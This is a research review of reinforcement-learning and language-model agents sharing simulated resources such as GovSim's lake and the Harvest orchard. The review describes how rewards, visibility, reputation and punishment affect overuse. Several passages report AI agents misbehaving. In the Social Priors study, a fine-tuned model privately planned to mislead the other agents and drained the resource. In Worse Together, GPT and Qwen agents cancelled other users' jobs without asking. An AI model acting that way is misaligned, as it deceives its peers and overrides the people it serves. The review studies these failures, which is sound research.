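If every agent receives the group's total reward, none can gain at the group's expense. The agents may still struggle to coordinate, but they no longer face a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues, who want to explain how individuals come to cooperate, object that training agents on the joint reward assumes that problem away. The objection applies fully to the α-fair experiments, in which every agent maximizes the same objective.

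This objection is weaker for rewards that resemble human preferences. In a typical laboratory game in which people can share money with an anonymous stranger, most give away between 10% and 50% of it. A purely selfish reward is therefore also an assumption about people, and often a poor one. The self-interest level also avoids part of the objection, because it measures *how much* the reward must change before cooperation becomes worthwhile.

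Even then, the temptation to be selfish remains in the original game. The paper that introduced that measure tested groups that mixed agents trained to share rewards with agents trained to be selfish, and counted only the apples each one ate. An agent got more apples by being selfish, no matter how many of the others cooperated. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and that they sustained cooperation only when the whole group consisted of them.

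I think whether the new reward solves the original dilemma depends on whether anything keeps that reward in place. If agents can leave the exchange whenever they like, they face the dilemma again when deciding whether to stay. If they can't leave, the new reward has solved the original dilemma, but much of the effect comes from whatever binds them to it.

### Taxes, shares and quotas

A real institution could reproduce some of these rewards. In the lake, the fishers stop overfishing if each keeps less than 40% of his catch and the other four split the rest. A fishery authority could do this by taxing every catch at just over 60% and dividing the money equally among the other four fishers.

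If the authority kept the money instead of paying it out, the tax would take the same share of the extra ton caught now and of the 0.4 tons lost next month, so overfishing would still be profitable. Such a tax can still keep boats in harbour where fishing itself costs money. A tax of more than 60% on only the catch above ten tons would also deter overfishing, whoever kept the money.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* proposes that fishing nations exchange part of their profits, because quotas often leave the incentive to overfish in place. The proposal follows from the model, but the model's figure of about 30% for the share each party keeps does not apply to real fleets. Agents in Commons Harvest lose no reward by moving around, whereas a fishing crew has expenses, and it would have less reason to go to sea or keep those expenses down if it kept only 30% of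 its profits. The nations would also have to report their profits honestly.

A quota can act like a reward with an upper limit. If inspectors confiscate everything above ten tons, a fisher gains nothing by catching twenty. But he would still like to sell the other ten, so the limit lasts only as long as the inspections do. The learned reward is closer to a payment for leaving fish in the water, and such a payment requires somebody to count the fish.

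An authority can publish each boat's catch so that fishers know whether they are ahead or behind, but it cannot set how much guilt or envy they feel. The agents in Hughes's experiments also needed this information, and the program showed each agent every other agent's running total.

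## What agents can see and say

An agent can envy a neighbour only if it knows what the neighbour has. Other reasons for holding back depend on other facts, such as how much of the resource is left, how fast it regrows, how much the others are taking, and who is taking it. The simulation's designer decides which of these facts each agent gets.

### Four kinds of information

The table compares six simulations. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues built the two-agent orchard, Danassis and colleagues built the signal fishery, and the ripening orchard is the harvesting game in *OpenSocialJax*.

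| Simulation | Size of the stock | Regrowth rule | What others take | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging pasture | Exact total | Not told | How many are gathering | Not shown |
| Commons game | Apples in the viewing window | Not told | Events in the window | Not shown |
| Two-agent orchard | Every apple | Not told | Everything | Obvious, with only one other agent |
| Signal fishery | Not shown | Not told | Not shown | Not shown |
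| GovSim | Exact total | Told | Every catch | Names |
| Ripening orchard | Apples in the viewing window | Partly told | Events in the window | Letters |

Knowing the size of the stock is of little use to an agent that doesn't know the regrowth rule. A pasture of 500 units can supply 2.5 units per step without shrinking if it grows by 0.5%, but 10 units if it grows by 2%. An agent can sometimes work out the rule. Suppose ten foragers share 5,000 units and each gathers 5. If the stock falls only to 4,975, then 25 of the 50 units they took must have regrown. An agent needs some memory to work this out, because it has to compare two successive readings.

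An agent that knows the stock and its growth rule can also work out how much the others took, but only in total. Suppose one of GovSim's five fishers takes ten tons from a full lake of 100 tons and finds 80 tons there the next month. Since the fish double, the group must have left 40 tons, so the other four took 50 tons instead of the 40 that would have let the lake refill. He can't tell whether one of them took 20 tons and the rest took ten each, or all four took 12.5. If the fish sometimes grew more slowly, he couldn't be sure that anyone had overfished, because 50 tons that grew by 60% would also make 80. If he finds the lake full, he learns only that the others took at most 40 tons.

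Publishing catches solves this problem, though a catch doesn't always show how much a fisher tried to take. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adapts GovSim's fishery for groups of four to 20 agents, with a catch history for each agent and public messages. When the agents ask for more fish than there are, the program fills their requests in a random order, and some get less than they asked for. If the history lists only catches, an agent that asked for too much but was served last looks restrained.

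An agent can choose to harvest less without knowing who the others are, but it must be able to tell them apart to punish a particular offender or return a favour.

### How much of the orchard an agent needs to see

Groups of ten exhausted Payne and colleagues' pasture although every agent received an exact count of the shrinking stock. The reward still favoured gathering.

Agents in the commons game see much less of their world, but they can usually see everything that determines whether a particular apple is worth sparing. Regrowth depends only on apples within two squares, and agents can see 20 squares ahead. They can't see whether others are stripping a patch behind them. A local view would be a much greater handicap in a lake, where every fish counts towards the same total.

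Chacon-Chamorro's group let both agents see the whole eight-by-eight grid. Agents rewarded only for eating apples still ate the last one more often than those with the learned reward, so a complete view did not by itself give selfish agents a reason to share.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) asks whether agents can care about each other's rewards without seeing them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies that prediction to the other agents' observations and actions, as if it were in their place, and uses the results to produce something like envy, guilt or benevolence. In the main experiments the agents saw the whole map, but ordinary selfish learners still did worse in Commons Harvest than the best agents using this method, both in total reward and on a measure that penalizes leaving anyone with very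 little.

Agents that saw the others' true rewards collected the most in Commons Harvest, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, envious and guilty agents that had to guess the others' rewards produced more than agents that saw them, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. Guessing works best if everyone values apples equally. It also requires a lot of other information, since each agent receives everything the others observe and do during training.

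### Taking turns with a shared signal

In the 2021 fishery simulation by Danassis's group, each boat observed only its own effort and catch from the previous step. Catch per unit of effort in this model is normally proportional to the stock, so a boat that had just fished could work out how large the stock was. The researchers then gave the boats one more input, a number that all of them could see and that had nothing to do with fish. They compared it to the date or the time of day.

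1. The program counts from 1 up to a fixed number and then starts again. Each episode begins at a random point in the count.
2. At each step, every boat reads the current number, and its network chooses an effort between 0 and 1.
3. The boat's reward is its catch, and training adjusts the network to increase future rewards. Since the number is one of the inputs, a boat can learn to fish hard at 1 and rest at 2.
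4. As the boats settle into different habits, fewer of them fish at the same time, and each boat faces a more regular pattern from the others.

In one run with four boats and a signal that counted to four, two boats learned to fish on counts 1 and 3 and the other two on 2 and 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. Two boats with a signal that counted to three learned to take turns fishing on 1 and 2 and both rest on 3, which gave the fish time to recover.

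The researchers tested groups of two to 64 boats and ran each setting eight times. With the signal, the range of conditions in which the boats could sustain the fishery was 46% wider on average, and up to 300% wider. The total catch rose by 258% on average and by as much as 3,306%. Training was 13% shorter on average when fish were scarce, but 14% longer when they were plentiful.

The gain in total catch was largest where fish were scarce and fell below 10% where there were enough. Even in the four-boat example, the model's formulas imply that steady fishing at 40% effort yields about 92% of the best possible average catch, so taking turns could add little. The signal mattered more in large groups, where too many boats trying full effort in the same step could wipe out the stock.

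The count didn't have to match the number of boats. With 32 boats, a count of 16 raised the catch by 263% on average and a count of 48 raised it by 474%. But boats trained with another learning method, DDPG, never learned to sustain the fishery, with or without the signal.

Taking turns doesn't remove the temptation to overfish. Suppose half of 64 boats fish at full effort in each step, and the stock can support this. A boat that fished in every step would nearly double its catch but raise the fleet's average effort by less than 2%. The schedule can last only if the agents controlling the boats don't discover this, or if something stops them from acting on it.

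### Reputation and gossip

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) gave ten agents in Harvest opinions of one another, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent can see five squares in each direction. It raises its opinion of another agent that stands next to one of the last two apples in view without eating it, and lowers its opinion if that agent eats the apple. It also lowers its opinion of any agent that fires the time-out beam at an agent in good standing. If it sees no apples, it lowers its opinion of every agent in view.

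The agent then gossips by averaging its opinions with those of agents within a set distance. The program then averages everyone's opinions of each agent into a reputation and adds it to that agent's reward. An agent sees others in red if it thinks badly of them, and in yellow if it thinks well of them or has no opinion.

Without reputation, the average harvest rose to about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to strip the patches. With reputation, it passed 110, whether opinions stayed private, spread to agents within five squares or reached everyone. The wider the gossip spread, the later into the episode agents kept finding apples. But gossip that reached everyone also made the harvest less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then could not avoid others who knew about it, and may have suffered repeated time-outs.

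Much of the improvement probably came from rewarding agents for their reputation. A perfect reputation earns one point per step, as much as eating an apple at every step, and the agents ate only about 110 apples in an episode of several hundred steps. The harvest more than doubled even without gossip, when the program still collected everyone's private opinions and rewarded each agent accordingly.

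An earlier project by Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski supports this explanation. They also put ten agents in a copy of Harvest and showed each agent the reputations of those in view, but did not change the rewards. An agent's reputation fell when it fired the beam or ate an apple, especially an isolated one, and rose when it passed an apple without eating it. The agents fired slightly less often, but their rewards, equality and harvest timing barely changed. The researchers had decided against rewarding agents for reputation because they considered it unrealistic, and they later concluded that their alternative was much harder than they had expected.

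The two projects used different scoring rules and different code, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wu and Silva could test the explanation directly by rewarding agents for reputation without showing the colours, then showing the colours without the reward.

Reputation also depends on blaming the right agent. Under Wu and Silva's rules, an agent that wanders past a bare patch loses standing along with those who stripped it. The rules assume that agents gossip truthfully. An agent that could lie would have a good reason to slander its competitors, since nobody loses standing by firing at an agent with a bad reputation.

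In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents in randomly drawn groups of five, the reach of gossip made little difference. Agents with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds at every gossip distance tested, while those without it learned to defect. Wu and Silva say distance mattered little because each agent meets four others in every round and soon knows most of the population first-hand.

### Learning hidden rules while watching rivals

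The ripening orchard in *OpenSocialJax* tests whether language models can work out the rules as they play. The prompt includes the rule that a patch eaten bare stays bare for the rest of the trial. It leaves out how many points each colour of apple is worth at each stage of ripeness, and how eating an apple at each stage affects regrowth. There are about 60 million possible sets of these hidden rules.

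Each agent sees only an 11-by-11 window, and the agents can't talk or see each other's scores. The rules and map stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The program keeps a record of what each agent has learned, and each agent writes its own notes for the next trial. The researchers tested eight models, each as a team of five copies, with three different maps and rule sets per model.

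The agents kept learning about the payoffs through all five trials, and most models ended up knowing a similar share of them, but their orchards did not last correspondingly longer. The open-source and GPT teams stripped the trees early in every trial. The Claude Opus 5.5 team's orchard lasted longest in the second trial and failed sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of that team's agents, which were copies of the same model, noted that restraint was pointless because the others would strip the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays".

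No team's orchard lasted for a full trial, but that alone is weak evidence of overuse because the prompt shows the agents which step is the last. Better evidence is that most teams stripped their orchards early and that Claude's orchard collapsed earlier after the second trial.

### GovSim without conversation

*Theory of Scene* removes GovSim's monthly discussion, but its agents, five copies of a Qwen model, still see the stock and everyone's past catches. The researchers compared instructions for how to reason before choosing a catch. One is simply to choose the most useful action. Another, based on what psychologists call theory of mind, is to predict what the others will do and respond to that. The researchers' own method is to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and then to take the part that goes with the agent's label, A0 to A4.

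The table averages 50 games in each of the three GovSim scenarios.

| Instructions | Months survived, out of 12 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 3.2 | 155 |
| Predict the others | 3.9 | 207 |
| Divide the resource | 10.2 | 400 |
| Divide the resource, with others' past catches hidden | 9.8 | 407 |

The researchers say prediction failed because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that predicted did slightly better than those told just to choose a useful action. Agents that instead tested hypotheses about each other's strategies lasted 5.6 months.

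Hiding past catches made no significant difference to the agents that divided the resource. An agent can calculate a fifth of the sustainable harvest from the stock, the regrowth rule and the number of agents, without knowing past catches. But the researchers hid the catches only from agents whose instructions didn't rely on them, so knowing past catches may still help other agents.

The winning instructions also supply some of the agents' reasoning. The researchers removed an optional GovSim hint that tells each agent what would happen if everyone did the same, because it would supply the reasoning from outside. But their own instructions tell agents to look for things that one agent can take only at another's expense, and to divide those into separate shares. The experiment is good evidence that agents can share a lake without talking once they approach it as something to divide, but weaker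 evidence that they would think of dividing it themselves.

### When seeing more does harm

Seeing what others take can spread overuse. Suppose one of the five fishers takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take ten each, and the lake holds 80 tons the next month. If the other four saw his catch and copy it, the five try to take 100 tons and empty the lake. If each fisher instead looks only at the stock and takes a tenth of it, they take 40 tons in total, and the remaining 40 double to 80.

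Copying can also protect a resource if selfish agents learn to expect it, as they did with the imitators that Eccles and colleagues trained. Harvest had no existing measure of good behaviour for the imitators to match, so the researchers trained a network to recognize sustainable harvesting. The selfish agent had many episodes to learn that it would be copied, but fishers who copy a 20-ton catch empty the lake before anyone can learn from it.

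Knowing the size of the stock can even do harm. In the two-user fish war, rivals who responded to the stock size did worse than rivals who committed to fixed schedules.

Fishers who look only at the stock cannot stop someone who keeps taking too much. If the fish left in the lake double each month, but four fishers each take 10% of the stock and a fifth takes 20%, the stock shrinks by 20% a month. To stop him, the others have to know who he is and have a way to punish him other than catching more fish themselves.

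## Language-model agents sharing a resource

The language-model fishers in GovSim have nearly all the information that agents in other simulations lack, and they can tell an offender by name to stop. Most of the models Piatti's group tested in 2024 still emptied the lake within two months. Later models do better, but it isn't obvious why. An agent might keep the lake full because it can do the arithmetic, because it has read about the tragedy of the commons, because it follows its instructions closely, or because it is willing to give up some fish for the others' sake.

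### A month at the lake

Piatti and colleagues run all five agents on copies of the same model. Each agent has a name, such as Kate or Luke, and a list of dated memories. The program repeats the rules in every request it sends to the model. A month has four steps:

1. Each agent reads how many fish there are, reasons step by step, and privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The program carries out all five requests at once. If they add up to more than the stock, it hands out the fish at random, a ton at a time.
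3. A "mayor" announces every catch in a group chat, and the agents discuss the results. Each speaker can end the conversation or choose who speaks next.
4. Each agent writes down what it wants to remember for its planning, and the remaining fish breed.

The agents choose their first catch before any discussion, so if the group requests all the fish in January, none are left to negotiate over.

The researchers tried to word the rules so that they encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. But under the rules, every fisher's goal is to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". The rules also give an example in which a lake with 90 tons of fish recovers fully after a catch of 30 tons, and they don't mention that the run stops after twelve months. An agent that follows these instructions has a selfish reason to preserve the fish stock and no final month to plan for.

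### The 2024 results

Each model played each of the three stories (lake, pasture and river) five times. With equal shares and a full stock every month, an agent could harvest at most 120 units in a year.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
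| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

The researchers then removed the conversations for the four models that had survived most often. Over-usage was 21% lower with communication according to the paper's introduction, and 22% lower according to its results section. The agents mostly used the chat to settle on a limit, and in most conversations they agreed on one that the stock could sustain. GPT-4-turbo classed 54% of the messages as negotiation, 45% as information, and 1% in a category that included both punishing others and making excuses.

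In another experiment, each agent's memory included an extra sentence saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, such as 10 widgets per factory owner in the river story. The sentence was based on universalization, the idea in moral philosophy that you should judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. With this sentence, groups lasted four months longer on average, and each agent harvested 29 more units.

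To see whether a cooperative group could survive a greedy newcomer, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months. They then added a fifth agent that hadn't seen this history and was told to maximize its own profit without caring about the others. Five of 15 runs survived (33.3%), compared with eight of 15 (53.3%) for ordinary groups, a difference that chance could easily produce. There was a clearer drop in how equally the agents divided the harvest, from 94% to 72%. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

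### Later models and easier rules

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake story with three runs for each of the original models it tested. The same models passed and failed as before. GPT-4-turbo was perfect, with 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o also lasted all twelve months in every run, but its agents caught only 71 tons each. Its 53.3% in 2024 therefore averaged stories of very different difficulty. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3, nearly matched GPT-4-turbo.

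Smaller models could soon sustain the resource too. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, could do so. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

The highest scores since then come from games with different rules. In the equal-power game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each kept the pool going for twelve rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in 40% of its runs. But five copies of GPT-4o-mini had emptied Curvo's lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each, so the change of rules probably made the task much easier.

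In that game, each of the four agents can take up to 30 dollars per round from the 120-dollar pool. An agent earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. Suppose the group is taking 60 dollars, the most that the pool can replace. An agent that takes three more dollars earns one dollar but immediately loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder. The next round's pool is also six dollars smaller, which costs the agent another $1.50 if everyone takes the same amount as before. As long as the others hold back, a selfish agent has no reason to overuse the pool before the last round. Overuse is more tempting in GovSim, at least in the short run. If a fisher takes 11 tons instead of ten from a full lake and the group cuts its catch the next month to refill it, he loses only 0.4 tons. But if everyone keeps taking a tenth of the stock, he loses 0.2 tons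 in every later month, so after six months he has lost more than the extra ton he gained.

The payoffs also make the efficiency score misleading, because its formula, which the researchers adapted from GovSim, counts only what agents take. The group would earn the most by taking nothing, since a dollar left in the pool pays the four agents a total of one dollar each round, while a dollar taken out pays a third of that. GPT-4o groups took less than the pool could replace and earned an average of $1,052, compared with $925 for GPT-5 groups, but GPT-4o scored 0.81 for efficiency and GPT-5 got a perfect score.

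Rehm's fishery, which has living costs of seven units per round, is closer to the original lake. He tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. When the agents had no power to make laws, 72.5% of groups reached round twelve with at least one agent left, and 52.5% did so without anyone starving. Agents in this version can fail by being too cautious as well as too greedy. The GPT-4o agents in Curvo's lake averaged about six tons a month, which would not have covered the living costs in Rehm's fishery.

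*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* instead changes how the resource regrows, replacing the doubling with logistic growth. Models have clearly improved since 2024, but we can't measure by how much by comparing scores from such different games.

### Getting the sum right

Much of the improvement seems to come from arithmetic. Besides asking models to choose a catch on their own, Piatti's group gave them 150 problems on each of three skills: understanding how the simulation works, calculating the sustainable limit when everyone harvests equally, and calculating it without being told what the others would do. Scores on each skill accounted for 69% to 82% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. But a generally stronger model would probably do better on all of these tests, so the correlations don't show which skill matters. They also depend heavily on a few models, since most survived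 only very briefly.

The universalization experiment is more informative because it changes what an agent knows. The added sentence raises a moral question, but it also gives the agent a number it would otherwise have to calculate. Silverio concluded that the number accounted for most of the effect, and found that instructions with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. In Curvo's lake, the sentence increased GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve, and its agents caught exactly 120 tons each. Two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, still emptied the lake in the first month, so an agent must also be able to use the number. Van Erven and colleagues found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

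A mistake in arithmetic can also look like a breakdown of cooperation. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent, which tended to overfish in the first month, in a group with four copies of a stronger model. Every group with DeepSeek-V3 lasted the year, but groups with GPT-4-turbo, which had been perfect on its own, lasted only 3.7 months on average. In both setups, the GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch after talking to the others.

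The GPT-4-turbo groups may have failed because they kept to a fixed quota after the stock had shrunk. This could happen even if no agent exceeded the quota after the first month. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and every other catch is ten tons, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month, 60 in the third and 20 in the fourth, which is too little for everyone to take ten. The agents would have caught an average of 32 tons each in the first three months, the same as the average reported for these groups.

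### The same sums in another story

The story alone can change how agents manage a shared resource. Curvo's group kept the mathematics the same but replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and housemates must make some sacrifice to remove it. GPT-4o-mini and two Llama-3 models, which had all emptied the lake within two months, kept the house livable all year. Some agents suggested taking turns, which they hadn't done when fishing.

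The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid losses than to make gains, or that their training data includes a lot about sharing housework. Another possible explanation is that careless answers do less harm in the house version. An agent that names too large a number can empty the lake, but in the house it may only do more cleaning than necessary. The researchers could test this by having agents that choose numbers at random play both versions.

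Translating the rules into Japanese had little effect on survival. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months, GPT-4o lasted eleven and GPT-4o-mini lasted one. But DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 to 86 tons per agent, and GPT-4o's rose from 71 to 87.

A familiar story can also lead agents to hold back when they gain nothing by doing so. The 540 agents in Downes, Milletich and Hirst's flawed simulation held back even though their harvests couldn't affect anyone else. Some of the restraint in GovSim may likewise come from a well-known parable about overfishing. A model that had learned only the parable's moral would do badly if the fish tripled each month instead of doubling, because it would leave far too many in the lake.

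### What the agents read about each other

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept the lake the same and changed how the prompt described the agents' relationships. They told each agent whether it and the others liked each other, trusted each other's statements or were open to each other's proposals. They tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, with each kind of relationship.

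In groups of three, agents with good relationships clearly outscored agents with bad ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, but they didn't reliably outscore agents whose prompt didn't mention relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with or without good relationships, Llama-3.3-70B often gained a lot, and the other two models sometimes did worse. Even telling the agents that all their relationships were neutral changed the results. Similarly, the instructions tested in *Theory of Scene* more than tripled survival time without changing the model. A GovSim score therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt, and a small difference between two models may disappear if the prompt is reworded.

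### Are the agents willing to give anything up?

GovSim tells agents to maximize their long-run income, so limiting their catch is weak evidence of generosity. Public goods games give further reason to doubt that language models are generous. In these games, each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group, and a contribution costs the player more than it returns to that player. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in such games.

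This is consistent with the better GovSim scores of reasoning models if reasoning mostly helps an agent see what serves the goal it was given. In the lake, that goal requires leaving fish for later months. One exception to the pattern is o4-mini, a reasoning model that had the worst survival rate in the equal-power game.

A newer version of the newcomer test provides better evidence that disposition matters too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 invented news articles, research papers and other documents about how people use AI assistants. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit them. The tasks were the same in both sets.

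The researchers then put one of the trained copies in a shared-resource simulation with four agents that otherwise managed the resource sustainably. All 15 groups with the copy that had read about exploitative users exhausted the resource before month twelve, and in every run that copy privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. Of the 15 groups with the copy that had read about helpful users, 14 lasted.

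Both copies had about the same general ability, so a difference in arithmetic probably doesn't explain the result. The GPT-4o newcomer in 2024 was greedy because it was instructed to be, whereas this agent had learned its behaviour from documents about *users*. But it may have acted partly from distrust, since an agent that expects others to take the fish has a reason to take them first. In a separate game, the copy that had read about exploitative users expected people to return less money than the other copy expected.

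A more direct test could have a model share the simulated lake with four scripted fishers who each take a tenth of the stock every month, and tell it that fishing ends after six months. By the earlier calculations, the model would catch 60 tons by also taking a tenth and 73.8 tons by taking a fifth. Holding back would reduce its catch by at least 13.8 tons, and the scripted fishers would neither reward nor punish it. If the model also had to calculate both totals before choosing, researchers could distinguish a generous agent from one that had miscalculated.

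### Strategies written as code

People who use AI assistants may give them a general instruction and never look at the individual decisions. Willis and colleagues studied this situation with three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a shared resource, with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and then to turn the description into a program. This gave them 512 programs for each combination of model and attitude. In each of 20 rounds, the programs take either a full or a half share of the stock, which regrows under the rule described earlier. They can't communicate or identify one another, but they receive the stock level and the number of players that took a half share in the previous round.

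Having a model write its strategy in advance as a program removes some of the confusion in GovSim, because a program can't lose track of a conversation or misread the latest catch. Comparing the programs also shows how differently models interpret the same instruction. Across all possible histories of a short four-player game, GPT's collective programs held back 67% of the time, Claude's 51% and Gemini's 33%.

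The researchers then had each model's programs play each other in groups of four to 256. Groups of only Claude's or only GPT's collective programs did well at every size. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four even when all were selfish, but in groups of 64 even its collective programs scored only about 50% on harvest, on a scale from the worst to the best possible play.

In the last experiment, the researchers simulated 512 users who could switch to another model or attitude. Users played in random groups of either four or 64 and then compared their earnings with those of another user picked at random. The probability of copying that user was

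1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from −1 to 1. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time and even the most successful possible peer only 73% of the time. This is a weak preference for success, but the researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 generations. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
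|---|---|---|
| Users with a collective attitude | 56% | 19% |
| Most common choice | Gemini, collective (43%) | Claude, selfish (38%) |
| Harvest score | 91% | 15% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the make-up of the groups. If half of all users are collective, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of containing only collective users, who do well together and get copied. A random group of 64 will almost never be all collective, so selfish users nearly always have someone to exploit.

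Users in small groups also get back more of what they leave unharvested. When the stock is nearly gone, a unit left unharvested almost triples by the next round under this rule. If users share equally, each recovers about three-quarters of a unit in a group of four, but less than 5% of a unit in a group of 64. In groups of four, 41% of users had chosen Gemini's selfish programs, but the harvest could still be high because those programs rarely ruin a small group. The 91% therefore does not measure how many users were public-spirited.

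When the researchers varied how strongly users preferred successful peers, the numbers changed, but larger groups still carried the greater risk. The simulated users cared only about earnings, though, and could not talk, build a reputation or punish anyone. The researchers present the results as a warning about where such copying leads, not as a forecast.

### A shared budget that doesn't regrow

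Agents that share resources at work usually have to do more than choose a number. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between four and 16 simulated researchers each had an AI agent, and they all shared one overnight budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for computing. The budget was too small for all the jobs the researchers wanted done. The agents could start, shrink or cancel jobs and message each other. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result.

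| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator serving every user | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

This differs from the tragedy of the commons in GovSim because the token budget doesn't regrow, so sparing tokens doesn't increase the supply. Many of the agents also did too little rather than taking too much. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. An agent that never acts leaves its user's jobs undone, whereas an agent that never fished in GovSim would help to keep the lake full. Teams also scored worse when they started late and when they spent tokens on jobs they didn't finish.

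The most aggressive agents weren't necessarily bad for the group either. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because it freed tokens for more valuable work, though the users who lost their jobs' tokens might have objected.

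The researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams, which improved their performance at every team size. When instructed to rank jobs by value, teams with a leader also beat the single coordinator in groups of four and eight. This supports the researchers' explanation that no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

Paliskara's team found a similar problem in a simulated medical clinic, where an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. When Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they had most often offered a later day instead of moving anyone. Messaging had helped with the token budget, but here teams that could message each other succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 81% for teams that had only the clinic's shared notes and calendar. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act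 on what they heard from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the messaging teams' success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

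## Exclusion, punishment and rules the agents make

In Piatti and colleagues' version of GovSim, a fisher can tell another that he has taken too much but can't make him stop. Other simulations let agents remove a competitor, pass a binding law, elect a leader or report a rule-breaker. In a real fishery, somebody has to notice the offence, carry out the penalty and keep the offender away afterwards, which takes time and money. A simulation can give agents these powers without that work or expense, so its results depend partly on which powers the designer chose to include.

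### Twelve harvesters and a beam

In the commons game, a hit from the time-out beam affects scores only indirectly. The target misses the apples it could have eaten during its 25 steps out of play, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. For an agent that collects apples at a steady rate and has a discount factor of 0.99, a time-out removes about 22% of the value of its future harvest.

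Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents together on a large open map and gave all of them the beam. Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents wandered at random at first and gradually learned to head for the densest patches. Firing the beam brought them no benefit, so they learned not to do it.

The agents then became too good at harvesting. At the worst point, they had stripped the map of apples by about step 500 of each episode and collected less than half as many as they had when they moved at random.

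The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. When apples were scarce, an agent could gain by removing a competitor that was about to eat one. With more practice, the agents also fired the beam when apples were less scarce. Every 40 hits in an episode reduced the average number of agents harvesting at any moment by one, and the researchers attribute the recovery to this reduction. The agents hadn't agreed to eat less. In a separate run without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

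That comparison shows that the beam mattered, but not how. Agents may also have learned to stay away from patches where others were likely to shoot them. Another run could disable the beam and have the program remove randomly chosen agents just as often. If the apples lasted as long, the smaller number of harvesters would be enough to explain the result.

It is also doubtful whether the beam serves as punishment for overuse. An agent that has left the last apple in a patch is as easy to hit as one that has just eaten it. To call the beam a punishment, a researcher would have to show that agents get hit more often after they overharvest.

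### Territories and who gets them

One of the twelve agents did learn to conserve apples when the researchers let only that agent fire. It took over part of the map, drove the others out and harvested its territory slowly enough for the apples to keep growing. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining area. The armed agent moved around less than they did and collected more apples.

Like a sole owner, the armed agent could expect to harvest later what it left uneaten. But holding its territory took nothing except time spent guarding it, and none of its neighbours could shoot back.

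The researchers then gave all twelve agents the beam again and changed the walls. Three of their maps had apples in the same places, but the first had one entrance to each walled region, the second had extra entrances, and the third had no inner walls. The easier it was to keep others out, the less equal the harvests were. An agent that learned early how to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards for a long time, although the others had the same abilities.

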